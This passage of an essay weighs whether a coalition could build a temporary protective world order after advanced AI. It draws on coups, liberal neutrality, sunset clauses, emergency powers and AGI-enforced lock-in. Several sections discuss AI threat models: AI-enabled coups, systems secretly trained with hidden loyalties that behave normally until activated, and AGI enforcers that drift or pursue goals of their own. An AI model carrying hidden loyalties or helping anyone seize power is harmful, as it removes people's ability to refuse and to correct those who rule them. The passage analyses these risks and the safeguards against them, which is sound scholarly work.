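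Neither number transfers well. Most coup leaders are officers in poor countries with weak institutions. A dozen elected governments might behave much better, because they would have to answer to voters, at least at first. But Goemans argues that the threat of losing aid has discouraged plotters who would do badly in elections. The people who still attempted coups after 1990 were therefore unusually willing to hold elections, so the 74 per cent figure probably overstates how well guardians behave when nobody can cut off their money. The figures also leave out people who could have seized power but chose not to, some of whom might have been the most willing to give it back.

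The larger difference is that coup leaders rule one country among many. Donors can refuse to pay them, and neighbours can send troops, as they did in the Gambia. The soldiers who gave up power usually did so when somebody they couldn't control made it hard to stay. A coalition that had disarmed every rival would have left few people able to do that, so pressure would have to come from its own citizens and officials.

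### Armies that cannot refuse

AI might remove that pressure too. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to keep the state running. If AI systems could do this work, a few people could take over a country, even an established democracy, without persuading anybody else.

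Coups depend on people's cooperation, and some have failed without it. Goemans and Marinov recount that the Spanish officers who attempted one in 1981 forgot to cut the king's telephone line. He called loyal officers and told them to stay away from the plotters, and the coup collapsed. A government already in power can also fall if it orders its soldiers to fire on a crowd and they change sides, but a military AI system built to obey one commander would not change sides.

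Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways this could happen. A head of state might replace officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Developers might secretly train a system to serve them, so that it behaved normally until they needed it, even after a government had deployed it in the army. Or a handful of people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover with an ability nobody else could match. The danger would be especially great in a secret national project of the kind that worried Katzke and Futerman, because very few people would know what the systems could do or whom they obeyed.

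Well-designed AI systems might also make coups harder. The three researchers recommend building systems that follow the law and refuse to help anyone seize power, having independent experts check them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful ones. Such a system could guard against coups better than an army, since nobody could bribe it or threaten its family. But whoever controlled its training could change what it refused to do, so the coalition would still need people outside its leadership who could stop the leaders.

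The coalition could keep human soldiers, inspectors and engineers in positions where they could refuse an order, which would give the rest of the world some reason to believe that it might one day be made to step down. But its rival is handing its police and army to machines so that nobody can refuse. If that makes the rival stronger, every person the coalition keeps for this purpose puts it at a disadvantage, and someone who believes that restraint loses would advise the coalition to replace those people with machines.

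## Can a protective order be neutral between values?

Even if the coalition keeps its own leaders in check and sincerely wants to leave the big questions open, it has to write rules that everyone else must obey. People disagree about religion, animals and new kinds of minds, so it will want rules that take no side. Political philosophers have argued for decades about whether even an ordinary state can do this, and they mean several different things by neutrality.

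### Four kinds of neutrality

Many liberals think a state should be neutral between *conceptions of the good*, which are people's views about what makes a life worth living. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten distinguishes four things that can be neutral: the result officials want from a policy, their basic reason for adopting it, the policy itself and its effects. The first two are both kinds of intention.

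Suppose the coalition bans settling space for a century, so that people have time to argue about what to do with it. Settlers want to fill the galaxies with happy lives as soon as possible, because the expansion of the universe puts more galaxies out of reach every year. Preservers think humans should leave other worlds alone.

| Kind of neutrality | What a neutral state avoids | Is the ban neutral? |
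|---|---|---|
| Aim | Trying to make one conception of the good more or less successful | Yes. The coalition doesn't want either group to do better |
| Justification | Acting on a judgement about what a conception is worth | Yes. Its reason is that people need time to think |
| Effect | Policies likely to help some conceptions more than others | No. The settlers lose a century and the preservers lose nothing |
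| Treatment | Giving some conceptions more help, or more obstacles, than others | No. The ban blocks the settlers' project and asks nothing of the preservers |

A policy can treat groups equally and still affect them unequally. If the coalition gave both groups the same number of launch permits, a group that needed one planet would do better than a group that needed a galaxy. A policy can also have a neutral justification but not a neutral aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of a government that promotes one religion purely to keep the peace. The government's reason is neutral, but it still aims to make that religion more successful.

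In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls kept a version of neutrality of aim but gave up neutrality of effect as impracticable. He thought any just constitution would influence which doctrines lasted and gained followers. Charles Larmore defended neutrality of justification by appealing to respect for persons. He argued that because people can think and act on reasons, those who coerce them should rely on principles justifiable to them and set aside disputed views about the good life.

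Joseph Raz, the best-known critic of neutrality, argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that valuable ways of life often need political support, and that strict neutrality would endanger much of what people cherish in their culture. He thought there were many good ways to live, but also some worthless ones that a state should discourage. The coalition is cautious because it doesn't know which ways of life are worthless, so it can't easily follow his advice.

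Patten concedes a good deal to the critics. He bases neutrality on a value that isn't neutral, that everyone should have a fair opportunity to live by their own conception of the good, so other important values can outweigh it. He also holds that the state owes no neutrality to conceptions that are hostile to other people's self-determination, since someone who demands a fair opportunity in order to deny it to others contradicts himself. De Vries (2020) rejects this approach, arguing that states can't avoid giving some ways of life an advantage and that attempts to even out these advantages fail to respect citizens as moral equals, though he accepts that a lottery is fair in a limited range of cases.

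Patten's version still suits the coalition best, because Patten openly bases it on the value of self-determination. But the coalition would have to defend that value to people who care more about obeying God or preventing suffering.

### Nozick's framework and Kukathas's archipelago

A coalition that wanted to avoid such arguments might write as few rules as possible. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick concluded that no single society would be best for people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra. He proposed a framework in which people could found, join and leave communities of any kind, under a "nightwatchman" state that would only protect them from force, theft and fraud and enforce their contracts. A community could be communist or strictly religious, as long as its members had chosen it.

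Nozick knew that his framework wouldn't satisfy everyone. People who want their ideal community to exist somewhere can support it, and so can missionaries who hope to persuade everyone else to join, but people who want to force everyone into one kind of community must oppose it. Children were a harder problem, because Nozick thought they must somehow learn what alternatives exist. Somebody then has to check what each community teaches, which is more than a nightwatchman state does.

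Chandran Kukathas would leave communities alone even here. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he describes a good society as a sea of islands whose authorities tolerate one another and have no mandate to make one another liberal. His reason, in a passage Schliesser quotes, is that people's basic interest lies not in choosing their ends but "in not being forced to embrace, or become implicated, in ends we find repugnant". In his view, a community must let its members go, but it needn't tell them about life elsewhere or make leaving easy. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued against such views that a girl with little schooling who married young may have a right to leave but no realistic way to use it.

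A state sides with the child against the community if it inspects the schools, and with the community against the child if it stays away. Neither choice is neutral, and Nozick and Kukathas choose differently.

### A guard on every probe

*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization where MacAskill works, extends Nozick's minimal state to other galaxies. The idea comes from a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040.

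Ordinary policing would not work over such distances. If somebody conquered an inhabited galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and they would probably rather strengthen their own defences than punish the conqueror. Good defences wouldn't be enough either, because one star system could harm the rest without invading them. It could waste the energy of whole stars on launching ever faster probes to claim territory. If physics allows it, a reckless experiment might start a bubble of destruction that spreads at the speed of light. A cruel regime could also create far more suffering than factory farming does today, and outsiders might be unable to stop it. If a billion galaxies each had a million inhabited systems, and only one system in a billion went wrong, there would still be a million rogue systems.

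Every probe leaving the solar system would therefore carry a superintelligent guard, which would hold a decisive strategic advantage in the colony the probe founded. The guard would monitor heavy industry, computing and any new superintelligence, so that nothing could overpower it. It would enforce a short universal code: respect property rights, don't destroy the universe and don't create astronomical suffering. No further probe could leave without its own copy of the guard. The guard could also enforce contracts between distant systems, and perhaps collect taxes for public goods. The colonists would decide everything else.

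Forethought admits that this would be a lock-in event. The code could stop moral progress if it were too broad or too hard to change, but rogue colonies would get around it if it were too narrow or too easy to change. Forethought suggests delaying the probes until people have had time to reflect and know which dangers the guards must prevent. Legitimate authorities could later send amendments, for example after a vote, though these could take millions of years to arrive.

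Identical guards would share any flaw, which could be disastrous because they could overpower every colony. Using several designs would limit the damage but increase the chance that at least one is faulty. If each design had an independent 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, twenty designs would have an 18 per cent chance of including a faulty one. A single rogue system might be enough to destroy everything within reach.

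The guards would also have to watch people closely, which conflicts with some conceptions of privacy and freedom. Forethought would limit the closest surveillance to the gravest dangers. It also suggests the guards could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, although nobody could then stop a colony from creating suffering. It thinks no present government should have this power, and it would probably oppose its own proposal without a guarantee that the guards would enforce only the narrow code.

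That condition is very demanding. Forethought thinks the scheme may be close to the least lock-in that could prevent catastrophe, and the code is short. But the guard needs as much power to enforce three rules as three hundred, so the colonists' freedom would depend on the guard staying within its instructions.

### Choosing liberal institutions openly

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue in *Liberalism Forever* (2026) that markets and democracy are the institutions most likely to make the far future go well. They think people who worry about the long term put too much effort into imagining the best final state of the world and too little into the institutions that might help people find it.

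Goldstein and Salib use Karl Marx as a warning. He correctly saw that industrialization pushed wages down and concentrated wealth, and he concluded that capitalism was heading for a crisis. He didn't foresee that growth would raise wages, or that voters would demand a welfare state. Goldstein and Salib suspect that today's AI pessimists are also projecting a few bad trends forward and ignoring how liberal societies respond.

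They go through the standard arguments for markets and democracy and ask whether each still works with advanced AI and space settlement. Prices draw out knowledge that people can't put into words and reveal only when they choose between goods. A superintelligent planner could process more information than any market, but it isn't clear how it would obtain this knowledge. They argue that even if it could, it could not improve on how a market without failures allocates goods. They also expect AI to reduce some market failures by making it cheaper to detect fraud and enforce contracts.

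One of Goldstein and Salib's main arguments for democracy is that rulers who need more supporters to keep power have more reason to provide public goods. Suppose a ruler has $100 billion to spend. If 1,000 supporters are enough, each can be paid $100 million. A leader who needs 50 million votes could pay each voter only $2,000, so schools and roads are a cheaper way to win support. Elections also correct mistakes, because voters can remove a government without knowing which policy would be better. Goldstein and Salib think this matters more when the future is very uncertain and a dictator might live for thousands of years. They concede that another argument for democracy, that large electorates pool knowledge, will weaken as technology improves everyone's forecasts.

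In an invented example, they consider a small group with good morals that could end democracy and steer society indefinitely. Its seizure of power has a 20 per cent chance of success, and success would bring half of the best possible value, so the expected value is 10 per cent. Liberal institutions are certain to bring 45 per cent, so the seizure would need a better than 90 per cent chance of success to be worth more. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers a slim chance of a wonderful future to a safe and decent one. But the example assumes that liberal society survives, while the argument for protective preemption starts from the fear that it won't. If liberal society had only a 20 per cent chance of surviving and were worth nothing otherwise, its expected value would be 9 per cent, slightly less than that of the seizure.

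In reply to fears of lock-in, Goldstein and Salib say that no institution in history has had uncontested military and economic dominance, and that elections, separated powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent it. This is a strong reason for the coalition not to create such dominance itself, but a weaker reason to think that its rival can't. In *Liberalism Forever*, a Forethought interview, they discuss how AGI could make autocracy more competitive by removing a ruler's need for human supporters.

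They are also wary of the long reflection. At 3 per cent growth a year, the economy would be more than 360 times larger in two centuries. Somebody would have to stop ordinary growth for people to finish a 200-year reflection before changes on that scale. If the reflection just means continuing to argue while society changes, they think liberal societies have been doing this for centuries.

Their view is not neutral, and they don't need it to be. They judge institutions by how much welfare they produce, and the economic theorems they rely on treat welfare as people getting what they prefer. So they think a future with locked-in values could still be very good if people traded freely and governed themselves well. They concede that lock-in is more worrying if pleasure, art or friendship matters even when people don't want it. Schmidt, in *The Freedom of Future People*, also argues that people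 who care about the long term should be liberals, especially when they are unsure about morality, but his argument is about freedom. He accepts some limits on the freedom of people alive now to protect the freedom of future people.

### Five rules and the people who lose by them

An order meant to last would probably need rules on each of the following matters, and every rule would disappoint some sincere people.

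**No conquest.** This rule blocks both people who believe their faith must govern the whole world and humanitarians who would invade a neighbouring colony to free its slaves. Whoever enforces it must either put peace between communities above justice inside them or decide which injustices permit an invasion. The rule also leaves past conquerors with what they already hold. Still, nearly everyone has something to gain from it, because nearly everyone could be a victim of conquest. It also protects openness directly, since most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting lock-in resulted from conquest, as Schliesser notes in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*.

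**A right to leave.** Some communities believe that membership is for life and that anyone who leaves is lost. Others could not survive if most of their young people left. In 1972, in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, objected that nobody had asked most of the children what they wanted. A protective order would have to decide how much children must learn about the outside world, and who pays for people to leave when the nearest alternative is light years away. Commenters on *AI 2040* suggested that a believer might tell an AI assistant to keep him faithful for ever, and that others might copy him to prove their loyalty. Somebody would have to judge whether that instruction should count as a free choice, since it would stop him from changing his mind later.

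**A division of space.** In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill worries that whoever grabs unowned resources first may keep them indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib think clear property rights matter more than who gets them first, because trade will move resources to the people who value them most. Poorer countries may not accept that an unfair start will correct itself. In *AI 2040*, each living person instead gets a tradable share, which one commenter put at about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. The same commenter doubted that it was wise to give so much of the universe to religious fundamentalists, and a later comment warned that much of the possible value there would be lost. The reply was that the alternative is an all-out struggle over the future, and that agreeing to live and let live had worked better than wars of religion. Equal shares per person still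 leave out future generations unless somebody holds a share for them, and people who want space left untouched lose under any division that lets owners build. Dividing space therefore requires a judgement about who has a claim on the universe and whether anyone may use it at all.

**Limits on copying.** If each copy of an AI had a vote, a company running 101 million copies could outvote a country's 100 million human voters in every election. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the law might cap the AIs' share of the vote, limit their reproduction, require random variation in their political views, or install basic liberal values in them. The last option would give each new citizen the state's own values. Limiting reproduction would block people who think that creating more happy lives is among the best things anyone can do, but without a limit, those who reproduce slowly would be outvoted. To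 choose, the coalition must decide whether it is a loss when a happy being never exists, and how much influence the existing population may keep.

A protective order would struggle to stay neutral on the status of digital minds. If it treats them as persons, people who believe that only living creatures have moral standing must give up what they regard as property. If it treats them as tools, people who believe that software can suffer must live under an authority that permits what they see as enormous cruelty. That is close to the fate Kukathas most wanted to spare anyone. Putting off the decision doesn't help much, because in the meantime the law either lets owners delete these minds or it doesn't. The nightwatchman faces the same problem, because it can't forbid astronomical suffering without some test of what can suffer. *AI 2040* expresses the hope that a superintelligence could help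 work this out, but it would then be deciding one of the questions the coalition promised to leave open.

Some of these rules are more partisan than others. People with very different conceptions of the good can support a ban on conquest, each for their own reasons, but there is no sign of similar agreement about digital minds.

### If no order is neutral

Some critics think the search for neutral rules is a mistake. In a 1929 lecture, the German jurist Carl Schmitt described four centuries of European attempts to find neutral ground. After the wars of religion, people turned from theology to metaphysics, then to morality, then to economics, and fought over each in turn. Finally they put their faith in technology, because it seemed to serve everyone equally. Schmitt replied that technology can't settle any dispute, because anyone strong enough can use it. He also warned that people who fight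 in the name of humanity treat their opponents as enemies of humanity, and may then do anything to them. Schmitt joined the Nazi party in 1933, so his politics are no guide, but his warning applies to a coalition that says it is acting for everyone's future.

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe accepts Schmitt's claim that every political order excludes somebody, but she draws democratic conclusions from it. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argues that institutions should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight over policy but accept each other's right to do so. She considers claims to neutrality dangerous because they make a partisan settlement look like plain reason and leave the losers no legitimate way to oppose it. In later work, she preferred a world of several regional powers to a single global order.

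The political philosopher John Gray wrote in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000) that liberals have used toleration for two purposes. Some hope it will lead people to agree on the best way to live, while others want only a *modus vivendi*, terms on which people with permanently different values can live in peace. Gray preferred the second. But he thought that some practices, such as genocide and religious persecution, make peaceful coexistence impossible, so even his order would have to oppose the people who engage in them.

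MacAskill wants to preserve a plurality of values so that nobody locks in the wrong ones too early. Schliesser objects that this is different from accepting deep moral disagreement, which means tolerating closed-minded people who have no wish to explore. A coalition that keeps values plural only until it learns which are right would treat a strict religious community as an option it may later discard, whereas one that accepts lasting disagreement would leave the community alone even if people concluded, after centuries of reflection, that its values were wrong. The community therefore has good reason to ask which kind of coalition it is dealing with. Goldstein and Salib pose a similar choice to anyone who would let a superintelligence do the reflecting, between making people obey its conclusions and leaving them free to reject them.

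The critics are right that no order satisfies everyone, but orders differ greatly in how much they exclude. A faith forbidden to conquer its neighbours can still keep its temples and schools, govern its own territory and try to convert the world by preaching. If somebody turned all available matter into machines for producing pleasure, every other way of life would disappear. It also matters whether people who lose under a rule can argue against it in public and have some chance of changing it.

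The coalition can't justify its power by saying that it takes no side. To ban conquest, it must be confident that peace between communities is worth more than making them all alike. To ban astronomical suffering, it must also be confident about which machines can suffer, and it can't work that out from its uncertainty about values.

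## Can a protective order be built so that it can be undone?

Because the coalition can't write neutral rules, it will probably write some bad ones that later generations will want to remove. But whatever makes the order easier to remove also helps a value-confident actor who wants it gone, and may make the order easier to capture. An order that can resist capture may therefore be permanent.

In theory, a voting rule can usually protect a good order from fanatics while still letting governments end a mistaken one. Suppose each of the coalition's twelve governments has an independent 10 per cent chance of falling to fanatics who would vote to abolish a good order. If the order is a mistake, each government has an 80 per cent chance of recognising it. If any three governments can end the order, the fanatics have an 11 per cent chance of ending a good one. If ending it takes all twelve, a mistaken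 order has a 93 per cent chance of surviving. If it takes seven, the fanatics' chance falls to about 1 in 20,000, and a mistaken order has only a 2 per cent chance of surviving.

The governments' errors would not really be independent, since the same propaganda could reach them all. A bigger problem is that, after the vote, the people who run the machines that supervise the world may refuse to switch them off.

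### Hanson's objections

Supporters of a long reflection have suggested that it might last from centuries to a million years. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that enforcing it would take a world government. Preventing irreversible change would require controlling ordinary life, because many small choices add up within decades to changes that would be impractical to reverse. Preventing nuclear war, by contrast, requires stopping only a few exceptional events. After a few centuries, people might come to see a static world of philosophical debate as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group with a veto could prolong it forever.

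Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, writes that some people would expect to gain more by settling the galaxy first than by waiting for the debate to finish. The more likely it seems that somebody will break the agreement to wait, the less anyone gains by keeping it. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could maintain the agreement. Powerful computers might finish the debate in days, but the world could take a wrong turn before anyone built them.

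Defenders of the long reflection can reply that it need only forbid steps that are irreversible in principle. Hanson answers that reversibility depends on how much effort people will make, and that with enough effort they could perhaps reverse anything short of extinction. He is right that there is no sharp line, but some steps are still far harder to reverse than others. A country can repeal a bad tax within a year, while nobody could catch a probe travelling at nearly the speed of light. Hanson also allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, which is much less than a long reflection but may be all that a cautious actor needs at first.

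A year later, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he extended the objection to rules that limit competition between cultures. He guesses that competition might make values converge in the long run, but that they would converge much faster if a central body regulated the competition. He suspects that many people want such a body because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose, though he doesn't accuse MacAskill of this.

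Hanson offers no evidence about how fast convergence happens, and the speed probably depends on what the body regulates. An authority that only limits the size of countries doesn't need to judge their beliefs. But to enforce the limit against the largest country, it would need more power than that country has, and the authority's next leaders could use that power for something else.

Bostrom warned that nobody could emigrate from a bad singleton or point to a better example abroad. An essay from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, argues that emigrants have more reason than voters to learn about their options, because moving changes the government they live under, while a single ballot almost never decides an election. The essay concedes that a world state might make it easier to move between regions, and that a federal constitution might limit that state's power. But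 central governments have tended to grow in federations such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and constitutional limits often give way in a crisis.

According to the essay, a world government with a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year would have a 37 per cent chance of becoming one within a century. The correct figure is 63 per cent, and 37 per cent is the chance that it would not become a dictatorship.

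A protective order that banned only conquest and a few dangerous technologies would leave countries free to compete and people free to move between them. That answers much of the objection, but nobody could move outside the order.

### How ten years of rule could become permanent

MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, describes how temporary power could become permanent even if nobody planned it. The leaders of a world government could secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure it for another twenty, and use those twenty to secure it for forty. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. The scope of their control can also grow, from protecting only their hold on office to protecting particular laws or values. Society could therefore pass the point of no return long before anyone had the means to rule forever.

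Longer terms alone are not enough. If the regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling in each term, however long, it will probably have fallen by the end of its seventh term, 1,270 years after it began. But if that chance halves with each term, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

MacAskill hopes the same process could work in humanity's favour. The country leading in AI could pause its most advanced development for one month without losing its lead. Its leaders might then see that they needed another month, and later several more. Or the leading country might invite every other country to a one-month convention to write a constitution for a world with AGI. The delegates could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate it. People who would never agree to centuries of reflection might reach them through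 such small steps. He calls the goal *viatopia*, a society on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be.

In a comment on MacAskill's post, Jacob Watts pointed out that a world governed by one convention after another, each lasting longer than the last, is also gradually locking itself in. He thought this might differ from a government with a fixed motive and growing power extending its rule, because people who are deliberating may change their minds. But that possibility also makes it less clear why each pause should lead to a longer one.

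Arithmetic supports Watts. If the leaders have a 90 per cent chance of renewing a one-month pause each time, the pause will last ten months on average. For it to last centuries, the chance of renewal has to keep rising towards 100 per cent, as it does for a regime that can't be removed. So the pattern of renewals can't show which process is under way. The leaders' stated reasons can't show this either, since the juntas of the Sahel also said they needed a little more time.

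A better test is whether the people living under the order could end it as easily at the tenth renewal as at the first. After one month, AI companies would still have their chips and staff, and could resume work the next day. After ten years, the companies might have closed, and the inspectors might have become a large agency with its own weapons and allies in government. The order could then fail the test even if every renewal had been honest. It would help if the order ended automatically unless people voted to continue it, and if the voters did not work for the enforcers.

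Another commenter worried that openly describing a short pause as the possible start of a long one would make opponents resist even the short one. He was right not to want MacAskill to hide the idea, because if the organizers of a pause concealed their hope for a longer one, everyone would learn to distrust the next temporary measure.

### Laws that expire

A *sunset clause* ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and every law should expire after 19 years. He chose that period because, by the mortality tables he used, half the adults alive at any moment would die within about 19 years. He didn't think the power to repeal laws was enough, because factions and bribery could block a repeal that most people wanted. Madison replied that people would lose respect for a government nearing its end,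 that property would become insecure, and that the country might be left with no government at all.

Forethought recommends similar clauses for major new laws and institutions in the age of AI. A law might expire after 20 years. It might instead expire once computers had done a certain amount of work, because AI could cause a great deal of change in a single year.

Sunset clauses often fail because renewal becomes routine. Britain's income tax, which Robert Peel reintroduced in 1842 for three years, still expires every April, and Parliament always renews it. Sunset clauses can also fail when doubters accept a law because it will be reviewed later, and legislators then make it permanent. In 2001, the US Congress gave sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act an expiry date, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. It let the other two lapse in 2020, after several renewals.

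A British rule about the army has worked better. Since 1689, the Crown has needed Parliament's consent to keep an army in peacetime, and Parliament used to pass the law on military discipline for only about a year at a time. If Parliament had refused to renew it, officers would have lost their legal power over their soldiers. The deadline mattered because expiry would have hurt the people who held power, and somebody else controlled the renewal. The coalition could copy this by making its own access to the supervising machines expire while the ban on conquest stayed in force. If the whole order expired at once, the coalition could frighten everyone into renewing it.

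The international organization Intelsat shows that a temporary arrangement can lead to a fairer one. The United States and its partners founded it in 1964 under interim agreements, and it built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, the United States at first held 60.1 per cent of the votes, though important decisions needed a larger majority. In return for this share, it promised to renegotiate. It kept the promise, and the definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped any member's votes at 40 per cent.

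*Thoughts on AGI and world government* recommends this kind of interim arrangement for the first project to build AGI, in case the project becomes a world government. But the United States still needed other countries to use and pay for the satellites in 1969, while a project that controlled superintelligence might not need anyone else by the time it was due to renegotiate.

Some promises are also useless if they are temporary. finm (2026), in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, points out that certain deals benefit everyone only while the outcome is uncertain, just as a homeowner can insure a house only before lightning strikes. The coalition and its rival might each promise that, if it wins, it will share the future with the other. If the promise expired after ten years, the winner would have no selfish reason to renew it. An order meant to be temporary may therefore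 need at least one permanent rule, that its rulers must give up their power.

### Dictators and emergencies

In the Roman Republic, a consul could give one man total power by naming him dictator, usually at the Senate's request, for a particular task and no more than six months. In the best-known story, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, won a war and resigned after about two weeks. Niccolò Machiavelli argued in *Discourses on Livy* that the dictatorship was safe because the consuls, the Senate and the people's tribunes all kept their positions, and the dictator could not change the constitution.

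He contrasted it with the ten men Rome chose in 451 BC to write its laws, who served without consuls or tribunes alongside them. According to tradition, a second board of ten refused to leave office when its term ended, and gave way only after soldiers and common people walked out of the city.

Later dictators removed the limits. Sulla captured Rome in 82 BC and became dictator with no time limit to reorganize the state, though he eventually resigned. Julius Caesar's first dictatorship, in 49 BC, lasted eleven days. He later received the office for a year, then for ten years and finally for life. These extensions look very much like lock-in escape velocity, but a group of senators stopped the process by killing him.

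Carl Schmitt distinguished in 1921 between a dictator who suspends a constitution to restore it and one who uses the emergency to create a new one. The coalition would be the second kind, since there is no world constitution for it to restore.

Modern constitutions usually let governments declare a state of emergency, which can be hard to end. France declared one after the Paris attacks of November 2015, extended it six times, and then moved some of its powers into ordinary law in 2017. In the United States, Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. Congress could originally end an emergency by a majority vote of both houses, but because of a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, the president can now veto that decision, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house.

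In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. Wars and uprisings can cause both emergencies and democratic decline, so emergency powers may not explain the whole difference. But a coalition that took power to save the world would be acting in the same conditions.

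The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a remedy in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). After a brief period in which the government acts alone, a majority of legislators must approve the emergency for two months. Each further two months requires a larger majority, first 60 per cent, then 70, then 80. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, which requires 60 per cent for every extension after the first.

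Each renewal is harder to get than the last, which is the opposite of escape velocity. MacAskill's pauses could use the same rule. But the rule has a serious drawback if the danger lasts. In a coalition of twelve governments, an 80 per cent requirement means ten must agree, so any three could end the order. In the voting example, this gave the fanatics an 11 per cent chance of success.

### Clauses that nobody may amend

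A coalition that feared capture could instead declare its most important rules unamendable. Yaniv Roznai, a constitutional scholar, found that 17 per cent of the national constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944 contained unamendable provisions, compared with more than half of those adopted between 1989 and 2013. Article 79 of the German Basic Law forbids amendments that affect the principles of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, or the division of the country into states.

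In *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017), Roznai argues that the people delegate the power to amend a constitution to legislators. Legislators may not use it to destroy the constitution's basic principles, but the people can still adopt a new constitution. Germany's Basic Law says that it will cease to apply when the German people freely adopt another. On this view, an unamendable clause stops an ordinary government from taking over without permanently binding the country. This is a reasonable model for a protective order, but only if the people could replace the order against its rulers' wishes.

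Such clauses can also protect the wrong thing. In March 1861, the US Congress approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery in the states. The Civil War began soon after, and too few states ratified the amendment. Its supporters hoped to prevent a catastrophe, as the coalition does.

Constitutional limits depend on the judges who interpret them. Honduras's 1982 constitution limited presidents to one term and barred any amendment to that limit. The army removed President Manuel Zelaya in 2009 after his opponents accused him of trying to change it. In 2015, the Supreme Court set the limit aside, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term two years later.

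The political theorist Jon Elster came to doubt the comparison between constitutions and self-control. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he had used the story of Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he objected that constitution-makers often aim to bind other people, such as their political opponents or later generations. Tying Ulysses up was justified because he consented and would be glad of it afterwards, but constitution-makers can't justify binding other people in the same way.

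A coalition could fairly say it was binding itself if its rules limited its own access to AI, but limiting everyone else's access would be binding others. Elster also noted that, unlike Ulysses, who was held by the mast and his sailors, a society usually has nothing outside itself to hold it to its promises. A sufficiently determined army or court can therefore get around almost any clause.

### If AI could enforce a rule for ever

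In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AGI could provide such an enforcer. They thought an institution run by AGI could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant power might use AGI to enforce a constitution. The power would train an AGI to understand the constitution and give it the goal of enforcing it. All police and military machines would be designed to obey the constitution and to prevent anyone from building disloyal ones. The power would also store copies of the AGI in many places. Because later AGIs may change as they learn, it would reload the original from time to time to check them, as if people could ask the dead drafters of a constitution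 what they had meant. Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could verify that the other's machines were loyal to the treaty.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that people in liberal societies would create a dominant institution of this kind, since they already have contracts, elections and laws to enforce their bargains. This is little reassurance here, because the coalition would itself be the dominant institution. Goldstein and Salib also point out that AI agents might have goals of their own and come into conflict with the leaders who rely on them.

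Another difficulty is that no constitution covers every case. An AGI that keeps reasoning about new cases might accept a persuasive but faulty argument and end up enforcing something its makers never intended. Forbidding it to reason about ethics would make it more predictable, but it would then handle new questions badly. Comparing it with a reloaded copy of the original would show whether it had changed, but not whether the change was an improvement. Finnveden and his co-authors mostly argue that lock-in is technically feasible, and an order locked in this way could still preserve a mistake.

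Hanson thinks that even a dominant power would have to compete with alien civilizations in about a billion years, but that would do little to help the people living under it until then.

The older safeguards had a backup, because rulers die and soldiers can refuse to serve. Caesar could be killed, the Roman army could walk out, and Stalin grew old. If permanent enforcement does become possible, much of that backup will be lost, because machines that copy themselves and never disobey would leave people no such way to correct a badly written clause.

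The same technology could also make a promise to step down believable for the first time. The coalition could build its machines to stop obeying it after twenty years unless other countries voted to continue, and let those countries inspect the design. This would deal with the commitment problem better than any treaty has. But it would work only if the coalition couldn't retrain the machines before the deadline, which would also prevent it from correcting a dangerous flaw in them. The exception would be a design that allowed changes only with outsiders' approval.

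Even a reliable deadline would not make it safe to end the order if countries that showed restraint would still lose to those that didn't once the twenty years were over. The coalition would have to change that before the deadline, perhaps by giving every country defences that no rival could overcome. If it didn't, the other countries might vote to keep the order because they feared what would replace it more than the order itself.

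## What does the order the United States built after 1945 show?

The United States after the Second World War is the best-documented case of a dominant power building an order that it called open. Its leaders had few doubts about democracy or private enterprise, so it wasn't a cautious actor. But it was much stronger than any other country, it wrote many of the new rules, and even friendly governments wondered how it would use its power.

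### What the United States had, and what it built

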